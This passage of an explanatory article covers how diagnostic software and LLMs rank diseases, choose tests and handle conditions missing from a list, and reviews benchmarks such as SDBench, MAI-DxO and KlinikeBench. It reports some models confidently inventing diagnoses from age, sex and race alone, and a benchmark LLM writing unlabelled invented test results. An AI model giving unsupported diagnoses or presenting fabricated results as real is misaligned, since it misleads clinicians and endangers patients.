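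The distortion also extends beyond American categories. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* reports that Chinese LLMs tended to invent patients who were male, Han, well educated and well paid. In one model's high blood pressure cases, 79.2% of the patients were men, compared with 42.4% in national data. But the distortion does not affect every disease. *Fairness in AI-Driven Oncology* found no excess of Black or Hispanic patients in the cancer cases that three chatbots wrote.

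There is less evidence on whether any of this changes a diagnosis, and the effect seems to depend on how much other information the model has about the patient. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025) generated 500 differentials for a teaching case while changing the patient's sex, and did the same with race for another case. The correct diagnosis moved by an average of 0.24 places in the ranking between men and women, and 0.08 between Black and white patients. These shifts are tiny, but each comes from a single case. Small shifts are also expected from Bayes' theorem, since strong findings outweigh even a badly wrong base rate.

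Without findings, a model can rank diseases only by their base rates. In *Hearsay* (2026), researchers asked three models to interpret a medical image but gave them only the patient's age, sex and race. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 named diseases for all 36 combinations of patient and image type. When the missing image was a brain scan, 98% of its diagnoses for older women were meningioma, a usually benign tumour, and 69% of those for older men were glioma, which is often malignant. Its diagnosis for younger women was mostly multiple sclerosis. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 invented diagnoses for only six of the 36 combinations, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused in most cases. The difference between the three suggests that developers can train a model to decline when it has no findings. A patient with two or three vague symptoms is a harder case, because the symptoms are enough to justify an answer but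 too weak to outweigh a stereotype.

Leaving sex and ethnicity out of the prompt would remove useful information along with the stereotypes. *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing* (2025) found that LLMs predicted diabetes better overall when they had these details. It also found that an LLM given only a patient's demographic group sometimes wrote that diabetes is more common in white Americans and sometimes that it is more common in Black and Hispanic Americans. An LLM with such inconsistent answers about which groups have more diabetes is not a dependable source for how large the difference is.

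A more promising approach is to let the LLM handle the language and keep the probabilities in a table. Feldman and colleagues report preliminary work in which an LLM extracts findings from a case and maps them to DXplain's vocabulary, which would remove most of the labour their comparison required. *MoBayes* (2026) pairs an LLM with a Bayesian program. On a set of 49 diseases, the combined system did almost equally well on common and rare ones, while an LLM alone did much worse on the rare ones. The study attributes part of that drop to the greater space that common diseases occupy in medical text. Some drop would be reasonable in a clinic, because a doctor who correctly favours common diseases will miss more of the rare ones. A better argument for the combination is that a hospital can see the base rates in the table and replace them with its own. Somebody still has to fill in the table,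 which took 15 person-years for INTERNIST-1's 500 diseases.

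## Choosing the next question or test, and when to stop

Somebody has to collect the findings before a program can use them to rank diseases. The 28-year-old with abdominal pain arrived with little more than that complaint. Her physician had to decide what to ask, which tests to order, and when to stop and call a surgeon. Many evaluations of diagnostic software skip these decisions by supplying a case summary written by someone who already knew the diagnosis. "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary," says Dominic King, who heads the health unit at Microsoft AI, in The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026).

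### Measuring a test in bits

One way to compare tests is to calculate how much uncertainty each would remove. Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely possibilities. If a patient has either disease A, with probability p, or disease B, the formula is:

uncertainty = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

This gives 1 bit when p is 50%, 0.47 bits when it is 90%, and zero when the physician is certain.

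Suppose diseases A and B are equally likely, so there is 1 bit of uncertainty, and a test is positive in 90% of people with A and negative in 90% of people with B. A positive result raises the probability of A to 90%, and a negative result does the same for B. Either result leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the test removes 0.53. A question that separates the diseases with only 70% accuracy removes 0.12 bits and leaves 0.88. A physician would need to ask seven such questions, each independent of the others, to learn more than from the 90% test.

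The same test is worth less when the physician is already fairly sure:

| Sensitivity and specificity | Bits removed, A and B equally likely | Bits removed, A already at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| 99% | 0.92 | 0.41 |

For a longer list, the uncertainty is a sum over all the diseases on it. A program with a table of probabilities can do this calculation for every available test and pick the best one. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) traces such programs back to one for kidney disease in 1968, with later ones for pathology and trauma. These programs performed at an expert level but never spread widely, because experts had to supply so many probabilities. Several recent systems still choose from predefined lists of symptoms and tests, according to *GraphDx* (2026). An LLM that works in free text can order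 any test, but it has no table of probabilities for calculating how useful each one would be.

Tests also differ in price. A question costs almost nothing, so it can be worth asking before a scan, even if the scan would remove four times as much uncertainty. Delay and harm are harder to express in money. A biopsy can cause bleeding, and a result that takes a day is no use to a patient who needs treatment immediately.

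Even bits per dollar would be a poor guide on its own, because it treats all uncertainty as equally important. Distinguishing between two viral infections that both need rest and fluids can remove a full bit without changing the patient's care. Ectopic pregnancy, at its base rate of 0.4% in the Kyoto study, contributes less than 0.04 bits of uncertainty, so a program that chose tests only by how many bits they remove would test for it last.

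### Thresholds for treating and testing

In 1975 the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published a rule that takes the stakes into account. Treating a patient who has the disease does some amount of good, and treating one who doesn't have it does some amount of harm. If the disease has probability p, the expected good is p × benefit and the expected harm is (1 − p) × harm. They are equal when:

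p = harm ÷ (harm + benefit)

The physician should treat only when the probability of disease is above this treatment threshold. If removing an inflamed appendix does four times as much good as a needless operation does harm, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 20%.

Few surgeons would operate at 20%, because they can order a scan first. Pauker and Kassirer added tests to the rule in 1980, which splits the single threshold into two:

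lower threshold = (false-positive rate × harm + test harm) ÷ (false-positive rate × harm + sensitivity × benefit)

upper threshold = (specificity × harm − test harm) ÷ (specificity × harm + false-negative rate × benefit)

Test harm covers everything bad about the test, including its price and the delay, measured in the same units as the harm of treatment. Below the lower threshold the physician neither tests nor treats, and above the upper one the physician treats without testing. If a scan for appendicitis has 95% sensitivity and specificity and does a hundredth as much harm as a needless operation, the thresholds are about 1.6% and 82%. The invented patient from the surgical ward, with a 90% probability of appendicitis, would go straight to surgery. At the walk-in clinic, where the same findings gave a probability of 60%, the patient would have the scan first.

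The rule also determines when to stop testing. Once the probability is outside the testing range of every available test, another test isn't worth doing.

A must-not-miss condition has a very low threshold because the benefit of catching it is so large. If finding an ectopic pregnancy does 1,000 times as much good as an unnecessary ultrasound does harm, an ultrasound is justified at any probability above 0.1%. A pregnancy test that detects 99% of ectopic pregnancies, is positive in 5% of other women, and does a twentieth of the ultrasound's harm would then have a testing range of about 0.01% to 8%. A woman at the Kyoto base rate of 0.4% is well inside that range, so she should have the pregnancy test even though it removes almost no uncertainty, measured in bits.

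All these figures for harm and benefit are made up, and real ones are hard to obtain. Two physicians can agree on the probability of a disease but disagree about testing for it, because they differ on how bad it would be to miss a case. Readers can at least see how the published formula weighs harm against benefit, whereas an LLM that recommends a scan has made some such trade-off without showing it.

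### How SDBench works

Nori and colleagues at Microsoft built the best-known test of whether an LLM can work through a case step by step, the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark (SDBench). It began with 304 consecutive cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025 from its clinicopathological conferences, where physicians discuss a patient who was hard to diagnose.

Each case begins with two or three sentences. In one example, a 29-year-old woman has a sore throat, with swelling and bleeding near a tonsil, and antibiotics have not helped. At every turn, the diagnostic agent, which can be a program or a human physician, can ask questions, order tests, or commit to a diagnosis. It can commit only once. LLMs run the other parts of the exercise.

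*The gatekeeper* is an LLM (OpenAI's o4-mini) with the whole case file, including the diagnosis. It releases a finding only if the agent asks for it. It returns a result for a "complete blood count" but refuses an order for "blood work" as too vague. Its instructions forbid it to interpret results or give hints, and it withholds a finding that would settle the case until the agent orders the exact test.

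Agents often asked for information the published case did not mention. At first the gatekeeper replied that it was not available, but this revealed what the original doctors had not investigated. The researchers then had the gatekeeper invent a realistic result that fit the case, without labelling it as invented. Physicians who checked 508 of the gatekeeper's answers flagged eight as possibly inappropriate and concluded that none of them revealed the diagnosis.

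*The judge* is another LLM (OpenAI's o3), which scores the agent's diagnosis against the published one from 1 to 5. A 4 means the agent named the right disease but missed a detail that would hardly change the treatment. Scores of 4 and 5 count as correct. Physicians graded 112 of the same diagnoses and disagreed with the judge on five. In four of those, they thought the judge had been too strict.

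The cost estimate includes $300 for each visit, which covers any number of consecutive questions. For tests, an LLM converts each order to standard US billing codes, and the program looks up the price in a 2023 list from a large American health system.

### MAI-DxO's five simulated doctors

The same team built the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator, or MAI-DxO, to do well on this benchmark. It isn't a newly trained model. It is a set of instructions that make an existing LLM play five doctors who discuss the case:

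- *Dr. Hypothesis* keeps a list of the three most likely conditions, with probabilities, and updates it after every finding.
- *Dr. Test-Chooser* picks up to three tests per round that best separate the leading conditions.
- *Dr. Challenger* looks for evidence against the favourite and proposes tests that could prove it wrong.
- *Dr. Stewardship* argues for cheaper tests that would be just as informative and vetoes expensive ones that are unlikely to help.
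- *Dr. Checklist* makes sure that the test names are valid and the reasoning is consistent.

After each discussion, the panel asks questions, orders tests or, if it is certain enough, commits to a diagnosis. The program then prompts the panel to consider whether any further test could confirm or rule out the diagnosis. An optional step estimates the price of the proposed tests and lets the panel cancel them.

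These roles cover much of what the formulas do. Dr. Test-Chooser looks for the most informative tests, Dr. Stewardship weighs that information against the tests' cost, and Dr. Challenger guards against premature closure, which clinicians are prone to. But the LLM does all of this in words, without calculating the information gain or the thresholds. No role has the job of ruling out a must-not-miss condition that has dropped out of the top three.

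In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had become intoxicated by drinking hand sanitizer. The o3 model on its own fixed on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and a recording of the brain's electrical activity, and gave a wrong diagnosis after spending $3,431. With MAI-DxO's instructions and roles, the same model considered poisons available in a hospital in the first round. It asked about hand sanitizer, the patient admitted drinking it, and a blood test confirmed it. The total cost was $795.

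### The 2025 preprint and the 2026 paper in *Science*

Nori and colleagues published their results as a preprint in 2025, and *Science* published a revised version on October 22, 2026. For the preprint, they recruited 17 primary-care physicians and four hospital generalists from the US and UK, with a median of 12 years' experience. The physicians worked on the 56 newest cases through a text chat, without search engines or other references. They diagnosed 19.9% correctly at an average cost of $2,963, and the best of them diagnosed 41% correctly.

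MAI-DxO, running on o3, diagnosed 81.9% of the 304 cases correctly at $4,735 per case. A version that pooled the work of several panels reached 85.5% at $7,184, and a version with a budget reached 79.9% at about $2,400. Only the budgeted version was both cheaper and more accurate than the physicians.

The *Science* version improved on the earlier one by letting physicians consult textbooks and the internet, and by adding 325 records of patients admitted to hospital by an emergency department. ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) report the new figures.

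| Correct diagnoses | Preprint, 2025 | *Science*, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Published hard cases: MAI-DxO | 81.9% (standard version) | 83.2% |
| Published hard cases: generalists without references | 19.9% | 22% |
| Published hard cases: generalists with references | not tested | 36.1% |
| Emergency department records: MAI-DxO | not tested | 80.3% |
| Emergency department records: generalists | not tested | 46.8% |

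The preprint's main claim was that MAI-DxO was four times as accurate as physicians. When physicians can use references, the ratio drops to 2.3 on the published cases and 1.7 on the emergency records. These comparisons are fairer, since a physician with a puzzling patient looks things up. MAI-DxO still leads by 47 percentage points on the published cases and 33 on the emergency records, which is too much for any one flaw in the method to explain.

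The emergency records are the more important addition because the journal's cases were chosen to be rare and strange, and include no healthy people or harmless complaints. An agent that always diagnosed something rare would do well on them but raise many false alarms in a clinic. Nori and colleagues acknowledge in the preprint that they could not measure false alarms. The emergency records are closer to everyday practice, but they cover only patients ill enough to be admitted and leave out the many who go home with nothing found.

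### How much of the lead is real

One objection is that the study compared MAI-DxO with generalists working alone. A family doctor who suspects a rare cancer refers the patient to an oncologist, and EconoTimes notes that the comparison did not include teams of specialists. Nori and colleagues ask in the preprint whether an AI system with such broad knowledge should be measured against one physician or a whole hospital. A lone generalist is the right comparison for a rural clinic with no specialist within reach, but the study doesn't show that MAI-DxO would beat the doctors who already see such patients at a teaching hospital. The physicians in the preprint also spent an average of only 11.8 minutes on each case, and they worked with simulated patients.

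The invented findings are a more serious problem. The preprint includes one complete transcript, which labels the gatekeeper's answers that came from the published case. The patient was a 63-year-old woman with breathlessness and swelling, and MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed Erdheim-Chester disease, a rare disorder in which certain immune cells build up in the body's tissues. Of the 21 answers it received, 12 were invented. One was the normal blood test that made it drop its first guess, a different inflammatory disease. Others were the leg X-rays and the microscope report on a biopsy, both of which described textbook signs of Erdheim-Chester disease. A genetic test result that supported the diagnosis was real.

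The gatekeeper had access to the diagnosis when it wrote those results. Real tests can be ambiguous or wrong, but results invented to fit the case will tend to point to the right diagnosis. Physicians also received invented results, so this inflates everyone's score and may not affect the gap much. But it makes 83% a poor estimate of MAI-DxO's accuracy with real test results.

The case's opening lines also mention thickened tissue around the heart and the large blood vessels, which somebody must have seen on a scan. So the hardest choice, which test to order for a breathless woman with swollen legs, had already been partly made.

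Using a model as the judge seems to matter less. In the preprint, o3 both judged the answers and powered MAI-DxO, which is a little awkward, but where physicians disagreed with the judge, they mostly found it too harsh. *Diagnosing Before the Answer* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that its LLM judge also scored too low, by an average of 0.32 points on a five-point scale, before the team adjusted its scoring rules to match a clinician's ratings.

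Most of the lead in accuracy came from the underlying model rather than the panel of five doctors. In the preprint, o3 scored 78.6% with a minimal prompt, and the panel added 3.3 points, which was not statistically significant. Yesil (2026), in *Microsoft Diagnostic AI Beats Generalists On Hard Cases*, comes to the same conclusion about the *Science* version. Weaker models gained more from the panel, and the average gain across models was 11 points.

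The panel had a much larger effect on what o3 ordered. The average cost per case fell by 40%, from $7,850 to $4,735. In a trial on the 56 newest cases, ordering tests one at a time instead of in batches saved another fifth with no loss of accuracy, because an early result can make a later test unnecessary. That saving is partly an artefact of the benchmark, which assigns no cost to waiting, whereas real patients might prefer one blood draw to three. But the results suggest that LLMs can choose tests sensibly when instructed to consider what each test is for, and that a strong model doesn't reliably do so by default.

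Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO on patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

### Chest pain without invented results

Wu and colleagues took the opposite approach to missing findings. They turned 9,302 real emergency visits for chest pain into interactive cases, in which an agent that orders a test the hospital never did gets no result but still pays for the test. This avoids invented evidence, but a missing result shows the agent that the treating doctors did not think the test worthwhile, a hint that Nori and colleagues had removed.

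The visits come from MIMIC-IV, a database of hospital records that also supplied SDBench's emergency cases. Wu and colleagues warn that the patient histories in such records often state the diagnosis, because doctors write them afterwards. They had an LLM rewrite each history as it would have read when the patient arrived, then checked whether it still revealed the diagnosis.

Wu and colleagues tested physicians and ten open-weight models on 400 of the visits. The best model was right about half the time, far below MAI-DxO's 80.3%, but the two figures are hard to compare. The models were smaller than the ones Microsoft used, and the 400 visits included a large share of dangerous conditions. Missing results and stricter histories probably lowered the scores too, but nobody has run MAI-DxO on these cases to measure how much. Half is also a decent score by human standards here, since Wu and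 colleagues report that the newer models can exceed the physicians' accuracy.

More worryingly, the ten models missed between 24% and 45% of must-not-miss conditions. The patient had one of these in 139 of the 400 visits: a heart attack, a blood clot in the lungs, a tear in the aorta, a collapsed lung or pressure from fluid around the heart.

Qwen3.8-27B had the best average score and spent the least, a median of $105 per patient. It usually stopped at its fourth step and missed 30.2% of the dangerous conditions. Qwen3.6-35B scored slightly lower overall, spent $374 and missed 24.5%. The difference in missed conditions is only eight patients and could be chance, but it is what we would expect from the threshold rule. A model that stops as soon as one diagnosis looks likely will be right most often for the least money, but some of the patients it misdiagnoses will have needed one more test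 to survive. Developers who tune a model only for accuracy and cost would push it toward stopping early.

### Stopping too early, ordering too much, and not asking

LLMs, like people, tend to settle on a diagnosis too soon. A 2026 study by Rao and colleagues in *JAMA Network Open* found that models tend to commit prematurely when several diagnoses are still possible, according to M3 Global Research. When Nori and colleagues reviewed cases where o3 alone and MAI-DxO disagreed, they found that o3 had often stuck with its first impression, while MAI-DxO's panel had looked for contrary evidence and changed course.

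A model can settle on a diagnosis early and still order expensive tests, as o3 did in the hand sanitizer case while pursuing the wrong idea. Nori and colleagues describe its orders as reasonable for the diseases it was considering but poorly chosen for telling them apart. Weaker models spent little on tests but were often wrong, because they considered fewer diseases and so never ordered the tests that would have revealed the others.

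Some models fail to stop. Wu and colleagues limited each visit to 20 steps because an agent can get stuck in a loop, for example by ordering a test again after receiving all the results. Hulu-Med, a model adapted to medicine, typically needed eight steps but used all 20 in at least a quarter of the visits.

An agent can also reach the right diagnosis without asking the questions or taking the actions it should have. For *KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026), 35 clinicians wrote 333 cases, each with a list of questions the agent must ask and actions it must take, such as ordering a test or making a referral. An LLM plays the patient. The agent passes only if it diagnoses the patient correctly and completes everything on the list.

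Claude Opus 5 diagnosed 90.7% of cases correctly and passed 29.4%, the highest pass rate of 31 models. GPT-6 Astra diagnosed 87.4% correctly and passed 24.3%. GPT-5.3-codex diagnosed 84.4% correctly but completed the required actions in only 8.7% of cases.

The pass rate understates performance. A typical case has four compulsory questions and five compulsory actions, and missing any one of them means failure. An agent with an independent 90% chance of asking each question would ask all four in only 66% of cases. A question also counts as missed if the patient volunteers the answer before the agent asks. Competent physicians would also disagree about some of the compulsory items.

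Claude Opus 5 covered 89.9% of the compulsory questions but completed all the required actions in fewer than half of the cases. On a sample of 50 cases, raising the limit from 32 steps to 60 improved its pass rate only from 34% to 40%, and removing the limit brought no further gain.

A model that diagnoses well from a complete case may still be poor at interviewing a patient. Fang and colleagues also gave some models the patient's full history at the outset and asked for a diagnosis. GPT-5.4 did 12.9 percentage points better when it had to conduct the encounter itself, while DeepSeek-v4-pro did 34.5 points worse and the smaller DeepSeek-v4-flash 46.2 points worse. A hospital that chose between these models based on written cases could easily pick the wrong one.

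A fixed list of questions and tests may be part of the remedy. In the British trial of the Leeds program, more than half of the improvement in doctors' accuracy came from a paper form that made them ask every patient the same questions. A hospital could require an LLM to complete a similar list for each complaint before accepting its diagnosis. The list for abdominal pain, for example, could include a pregnancy test for every woman of childbearing age. Each list would have to be short, because patients below the threshold for a compulsory test would still have to take it.

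## When the true condition is not on the list

Suppose the surgical ward makes a pregnancy test compulsory, and the invented patient with guarding and pain that has moved to the lower right tests positive. The ward's program lists only nonspecific pain, appendicitis and gallbladder inflammation. None of these causes pregnancy, but a woman with any of them may also be pregnant, so the program assigns a positive test the same probability, 0.03, under all three.

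If the findings become 0.03 times as likely under every listed disease, the diseases' relative probabilities don't change. The program still gives appendicitis a 90% probability, although the patient may be bleeding from an ectopic pregnancy. This failure occurs only with a closed list, where someone fixes the possible answers in advance and the program cannot name any others. Bayes' theorem makes the probabilities of the listed diseases add up to 100%, however badly those diseases explain the findings.

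### Adding the fourth disease

Now assume that 2% of the women on this ward have an ectopic pregnancy. The other three base rates shrink to 98% of what they were.

| Condition | Base rate | Pain moving to lower right | Guarding | Positive pregnancy test | Product | Probability | On the closed list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonspecific pain | 0.588 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.00026 | 3% | 8% |
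| Appendicitis | 0.245 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.00309 | 41% | 90% |
| Gallbladder inflammation | 0.147 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.00007 | 1% | 2% |
| Ectopic pregnancy | 0.020 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.00416 | 55% | not listed |

When the list includes ectopic pregnancy, the positive test makes it the most likely diagnosis. If the test had been negative, its probability would have been 0.04%, and leaving it off the list would have made no practical difference. A program that omits it could therefore run for months without an obvious mistake.

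A small sum of the products can be a sign that the true condition may be missing from the list, but the program discards this information when it divides by the sum. Before the pregnancy test, the products on the closed list added up to 0.116, which means that about one patient in nine would have those two findings if the list were complete. After the test, the sum is 0.0035, or about one patient in 290.

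A low sum doesn't prove that a disease is missing from the list, because every added finding lowers the sum. An ordinary patient with 35 recorded findings will have a tiny one. A fairer check is how probable the newest finding was given the earlier ones, which here is 3%. But adding ectopic pregnancy to the list raises that probability only to 6%, since most women on the ward aren't pregnant. The check can prompt a physician to reconsider, but it will also raise false alarms over coincidences.

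Toma and Yusupov (2026), in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, propose a similar safeguard for diagnostic software in general. A second algorithm would compare each patient with the people in the training data and alert the clinician when the patient differs too much from them for the diagnosis to be reliable.

### How a patient falls outside the list

Rare diseases are the most obvious gap. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) cites figures of about 10,000 rare diseases, some 800 of which affect the skeleton. Toma and Yusupov estimate that covering all of diagnosis with one narrow program per task would take 50,000 to 150,000 programs, and that the devices regulators have cleared cover less than 1% of the field. They reach those totals by multiplying diseases by subtype, severity,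 patient group and equipment, and their more conservative count is 4,500 to 18,750. On either count, a hospital that assembles its software one task at a time will have large gaps.

No developer can list a disease that nobody has described yet. A program finished in early 2019 had no entry for COVID-19 and would have attributed its symptoms to influenza or another cause of pneumonia. Adding the disease once it was known was difficult too. Toma and Yusupov cite research on programs that were meant to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays but relied on irrelevant features of the images and failed at new hospitals.

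A patient can also have two listed diseases at once. The formula assumes exactly one, so each combination needs its own entry on the list, and DXplain's 2,680 diseases would form about 3.6 million pairs. INTERNIST-1 avoided listing combinations by diagnosing one disease at a time, but this failed whenever the program attributed a finding to the wrong disease.

In some patients, a drug causes the symptoms. Opioid painkillers, for example, can cause constipation severe enough to resemble a blocked bowel, and the remedy may be a different prescription. A program that lists only diseases cannot identify the drug as the cause, and a form that covers only symptoms will not record which drugs the patient takes.

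Many other patients, probably including many of the British patients in Price's study of abdominal pain, have no disease that anyone ever finds. A program that can choose only from a list of diseases would assign one to each of them.

Programs usually cover unlisted conditions with a catch-all label such as "nonspecific pain", which makes the list look complete. The label's probabilities come from everyone whose pain went unexplained, most of whom probably recovered. Someone with early bowel cancer and a vague ache will fit that profile well. If the hospital's records end when the patient goes home, "nonspecific pain" also becomes the reference diagnosis, and researchers will count the program's answer as correct. They would need to follow patients for months to find out which of them had a disease the program missed.

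### Taking the right answer out of an exam question

An LLM isn't limited to a fixed list of diseases, but a user can impose one by asking whether a patient has appendicitis or an inflamed gallbladder. Multiple-choice exams also restrict the possible answers, so they are a convenient way to test what a model does when every option is wrong.

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 100 questions from MedQA, a set in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and replaced each correct answer with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 of them. Six LLMs answered both versions of those 68, reasoning step by step. Accuracy fell from 93% to 84% for DeepSeek-R1, from 96% to 79% for o3-mini, and from 81% to 43% for Llama-3.3-70B.

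Choosing "none" is harder than spotting an option that fits, because a test-taker has to reject every other option. A model that truly reasons could therefore score lower when "none" is the right answer, although Bedi and colleagues argue that it should score the same on both versions because the medicine is the same. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025) found a drop from 63.2% to 28.5% on general questions and describes similar patterns in people. Bedi's team tested no physicians, so their study cannot show how much of the drop they found is specific to machines.

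Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, designed a cleaner test using mathematics questions, where a wrong option is plainly wrong. They counted only the questions that a model had answered correctly every time they asked, so ignorance could not explain a failure. Then they removed the right option, told the model to abstain if no option was valid, and announced a penalty for wrong choices. GPT-5 still chose a wrong option on 10.2% of these questions and Claude Sonnet 5 on 19.4%.

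Telling the model that every option might be invalid mattered much more than the penalty. Adding this instruction to a prompt that mentioned only the penalty reduced the rate at which Gemini 3.0 Flash chose a wrong option from 31.2% to 9.1%. Halving or doubling the penalty had almost no effect. Anyone who gives an LLM a list of candidate diagnoses should therefore add a sentence saying that the right one may be missing.

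Newer models have the same weakness on medical questions. *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 LLMs, partly on difficult cases from the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. When "None of the above" replaced the correct answer, GPT-4o chose that option in about 30% of the journal's cases and GPT-5.2 in about half, compared with 25% for random guessing. Larger models generally had a wider gap between how often they chose the right answer when it was listed and how often they rejected the options when it was not. Guo and colleagues suspect that the cause is training that rewards answers people find helpful, but they did not test this.

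These cases probably exaggerate the problem. Each one asks what the physician should do next, and removing the best action can leave another that a reasonable doctor would take. Bedi's team had a clinician screen out such questions, which left 68 of the original 100.

A high score on "none" questions can also be misleading. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues, 2026), 20 of 21 models did worse on altered questions from Polish exams. The exception, a medical model called MediPhi-Instruct, improved by 3.8 points because it tended to choose "None of the answers is correct". A test has to include questions whose right answer is listed, or a model that rejects every option will score well.

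### Recognition and reasoning

Another way to test whether models rely on recognizing the right answer is to remove the options. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) did this with 2,576 questions from three medical exam sets, and the average accuracy of 12 LLMs fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. GPT-5.6 Luna, the most accurate model without options, fell from 94.7% to 76.5% on MedQA.

Part of that fall comes from questions that nobody can answer without seeing the options, such as one that asks for "the true statement" about a particular molar. Lasik and colleagues kept only the Polish questions that make sense without options, and their best model, Qwen3.5-122B, averaged 63.1% across the exams. Even that may be too high. In a check of 743 answers from other models, the grading LLM accepted 270, while medical experts accepted 220.

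Memory of the exam questions seems to explain little. Nananukul and Kejriwal showed the models only the four options and asked them to reconstruct the question. Qwen 3.7 Plus succeeded 26.8% of the time, but in a sample of 120 successful reconstructions, 107 could be inferred from the options and ordinary textbook knowledge, so they didn't require memorization. Given the first half of a question and the name of its source, the models completed it almost word for word in only 10 of 2,160 attempts.

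So multiple-choice scores depend heavily on the options, and a model that gets 95% with them would do noticeably worse without them. The models may still be able to reason, since GPT-5.6 Luna answered three quarters of the MedQA questions without options, and the two models in Bedi's study that were built for reasoning lost the least accuracy. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, so the current size of the effect is unknown. A physician can still reduce it by describing the patient and asking what could be wrong before mentioning any suspicion.

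### Rare diseases

Letting a model name any disease, instead of choosing from a list, is most valuable when the physician has never seen the disease. Li and colleagues wrote one case description in Chinese for each of 40 rare diseases that orthopaedic surgeons may meet, such as brittle bone disease. Claude Sonnet 4.5, ChatGPT-5.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each named the right disease first in 36 of the 40 cases (90%), and DeepSeek-V3.2 did so in 27. On the same cases, 27 mid-career orthopaedic physicians averaged 42% and 15 senior ones averaged 59%. After seeing one model's suggestions, the mid-career physicians reached 69% and the senior ones 83%.

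That is a large lead for the LLMs, but the cases favoured them. Li's team wrote the cases from a national registry's descriptions of each disease, so each one presented the typical signs all at once. Real patients often have only some of the signs, spread over years. The physicians also saw the same cases twice in one day, which could have helped them the second time.

More importantly, every case in the set was a rare disease, so false alarms did not lower a model's score, as with the journal cases in SDBench. Suppose that a disease affects one person in 500,000, the upper limit for China's rare disease catalogue, and that a patient's findings are 1,000 times as likely with it as without it. Its probability is only about 0.2%. A good system would keep it on the list and propose a cheap test for it while ranking common conditions higher. Measuring this requires a set of cases in which most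 patients have common conditions.

### An "other" entry

The simplest remedy for a closed list is to add an entry called "other". Like any disease, it needs a base rate and a probability for each finding. On the invented ward, suppose "other" replaces ectopic pregnancy, with a base rate of 0.02 and a probability of 0.5 for each finding, meaning we don't know whether the finding would be present.

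The probability of "other" is 4% after the two original findings and rises to 42% after the positive pregnancy test, while appendicitis falls to 52%. The program still can't name ectopic pregnancy, but a surgeon who saw those figures would ask what "other" might be before operating. The program could then pass the case to an LLM and ask what else would explain it, without offering any options.

The weak point is the value of 0.5, because many findings are uncommon in every disease. Each uncommon finding a patient has would raise the probability of "other", until it ranked first for people with an ordinary illness and a few odd symptoms. Better values would come from past patients whose disease was not on the list, but the Leeds team had only eight such patients among 304, far too few to estimate how often each of 35 symptoms occurs.

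An LLM that is given a "none of the above" option may not use it. *Multimodal Large Language Models for Cystoscopic Image Interpretation and Bladder Lesion Classification* included this option for pictures of the inside of the bladder. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro recognized between 9.5% and 27.3% of the images that belonged in this class, depending on the prompt. OpenAI's o3 recognized 45.5%, and 63.6% once the prompt included examples. The same examples reduced the rate for MedGemma-27B, a medical model, from 13.6% to zero. A hospital would have to test the option separately for each model and prompt.

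### Abstention and calibrated confidence

A program can also abstain, meaning it names no diagnosis and either refers the patient to a person or asks for more information. One rule is to abstain when the leading disease's probability is below a threshold, such as 80%. This works when two listed diseases are close in probability. It fails for the woman with the positive pregnancy test, because appendicitis has a probability of 90% on the closed list. The rule needs a second trigger, such as a surprising finding or a high probability for "other".

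The wording of the option to abstain has a surprisingly large effect on how often LLMs reject wrong answers. In *CLEAR*, GPT-5.2 rejected the wrong answers in about half of the journal's cases when the option was "None of the above", but in only 25% when it was "I don't know" and 20% when it was "I need assistance". When offered both "None of the above" and "I don't know", it chose "I don't know" less than 1% of the time.

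In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) used an LLM to delete a key detail from exam questions, and separately added an option to abstain. Adding the option generally increased the models' uncertainty much more than deleting the detail did. Clinicians would want the missing detail to have the larger effect because, unlike an extra answer option, it is a good reason to hesitate.

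Calibration is a different goal, and good calibration can hide the fact that a disease is missing from the list. A program is calibrated if the diagnoses it gives a 90% probability are right 90% of the time. Calibration is still worth having, and an LLM's token probabilities were far from calibrated on the hospital records that Gao and colleagues used.

On the invented ward, 2% of women with abdominal pain have an ectopic pregnancy, which the program cannot name. Out of 10,000 such women, 1,181 have both guarding and pain that has moved. The program gives each of them a 90% probability of appendicitis, and 1,029 (87%) do have it, which is close enough to satisfy an auditor. But 76 of the 1,181 have a positive pregnancy test, and of those 76, only 31 (41%) have appendicitis, while 42 have an ectopic pregnancy. The average is nearly right because the program is badly wrong for so few women.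 To discover the error, an auditor would have to check calibration separately in patients with unusual findings.

### Prediction sets with guaranteed coverage

Conformal prediction gives a set of diagnoses instead of a single one and guarantees how often the set will contain the true diagnosis. Machcha and colleagues applied it to LLMs with a target of 90%. The method would work as follows on the three-disease ward.

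1. Collect 19 past patients with confirmed diagnoses whom the developers did not use to build the program.

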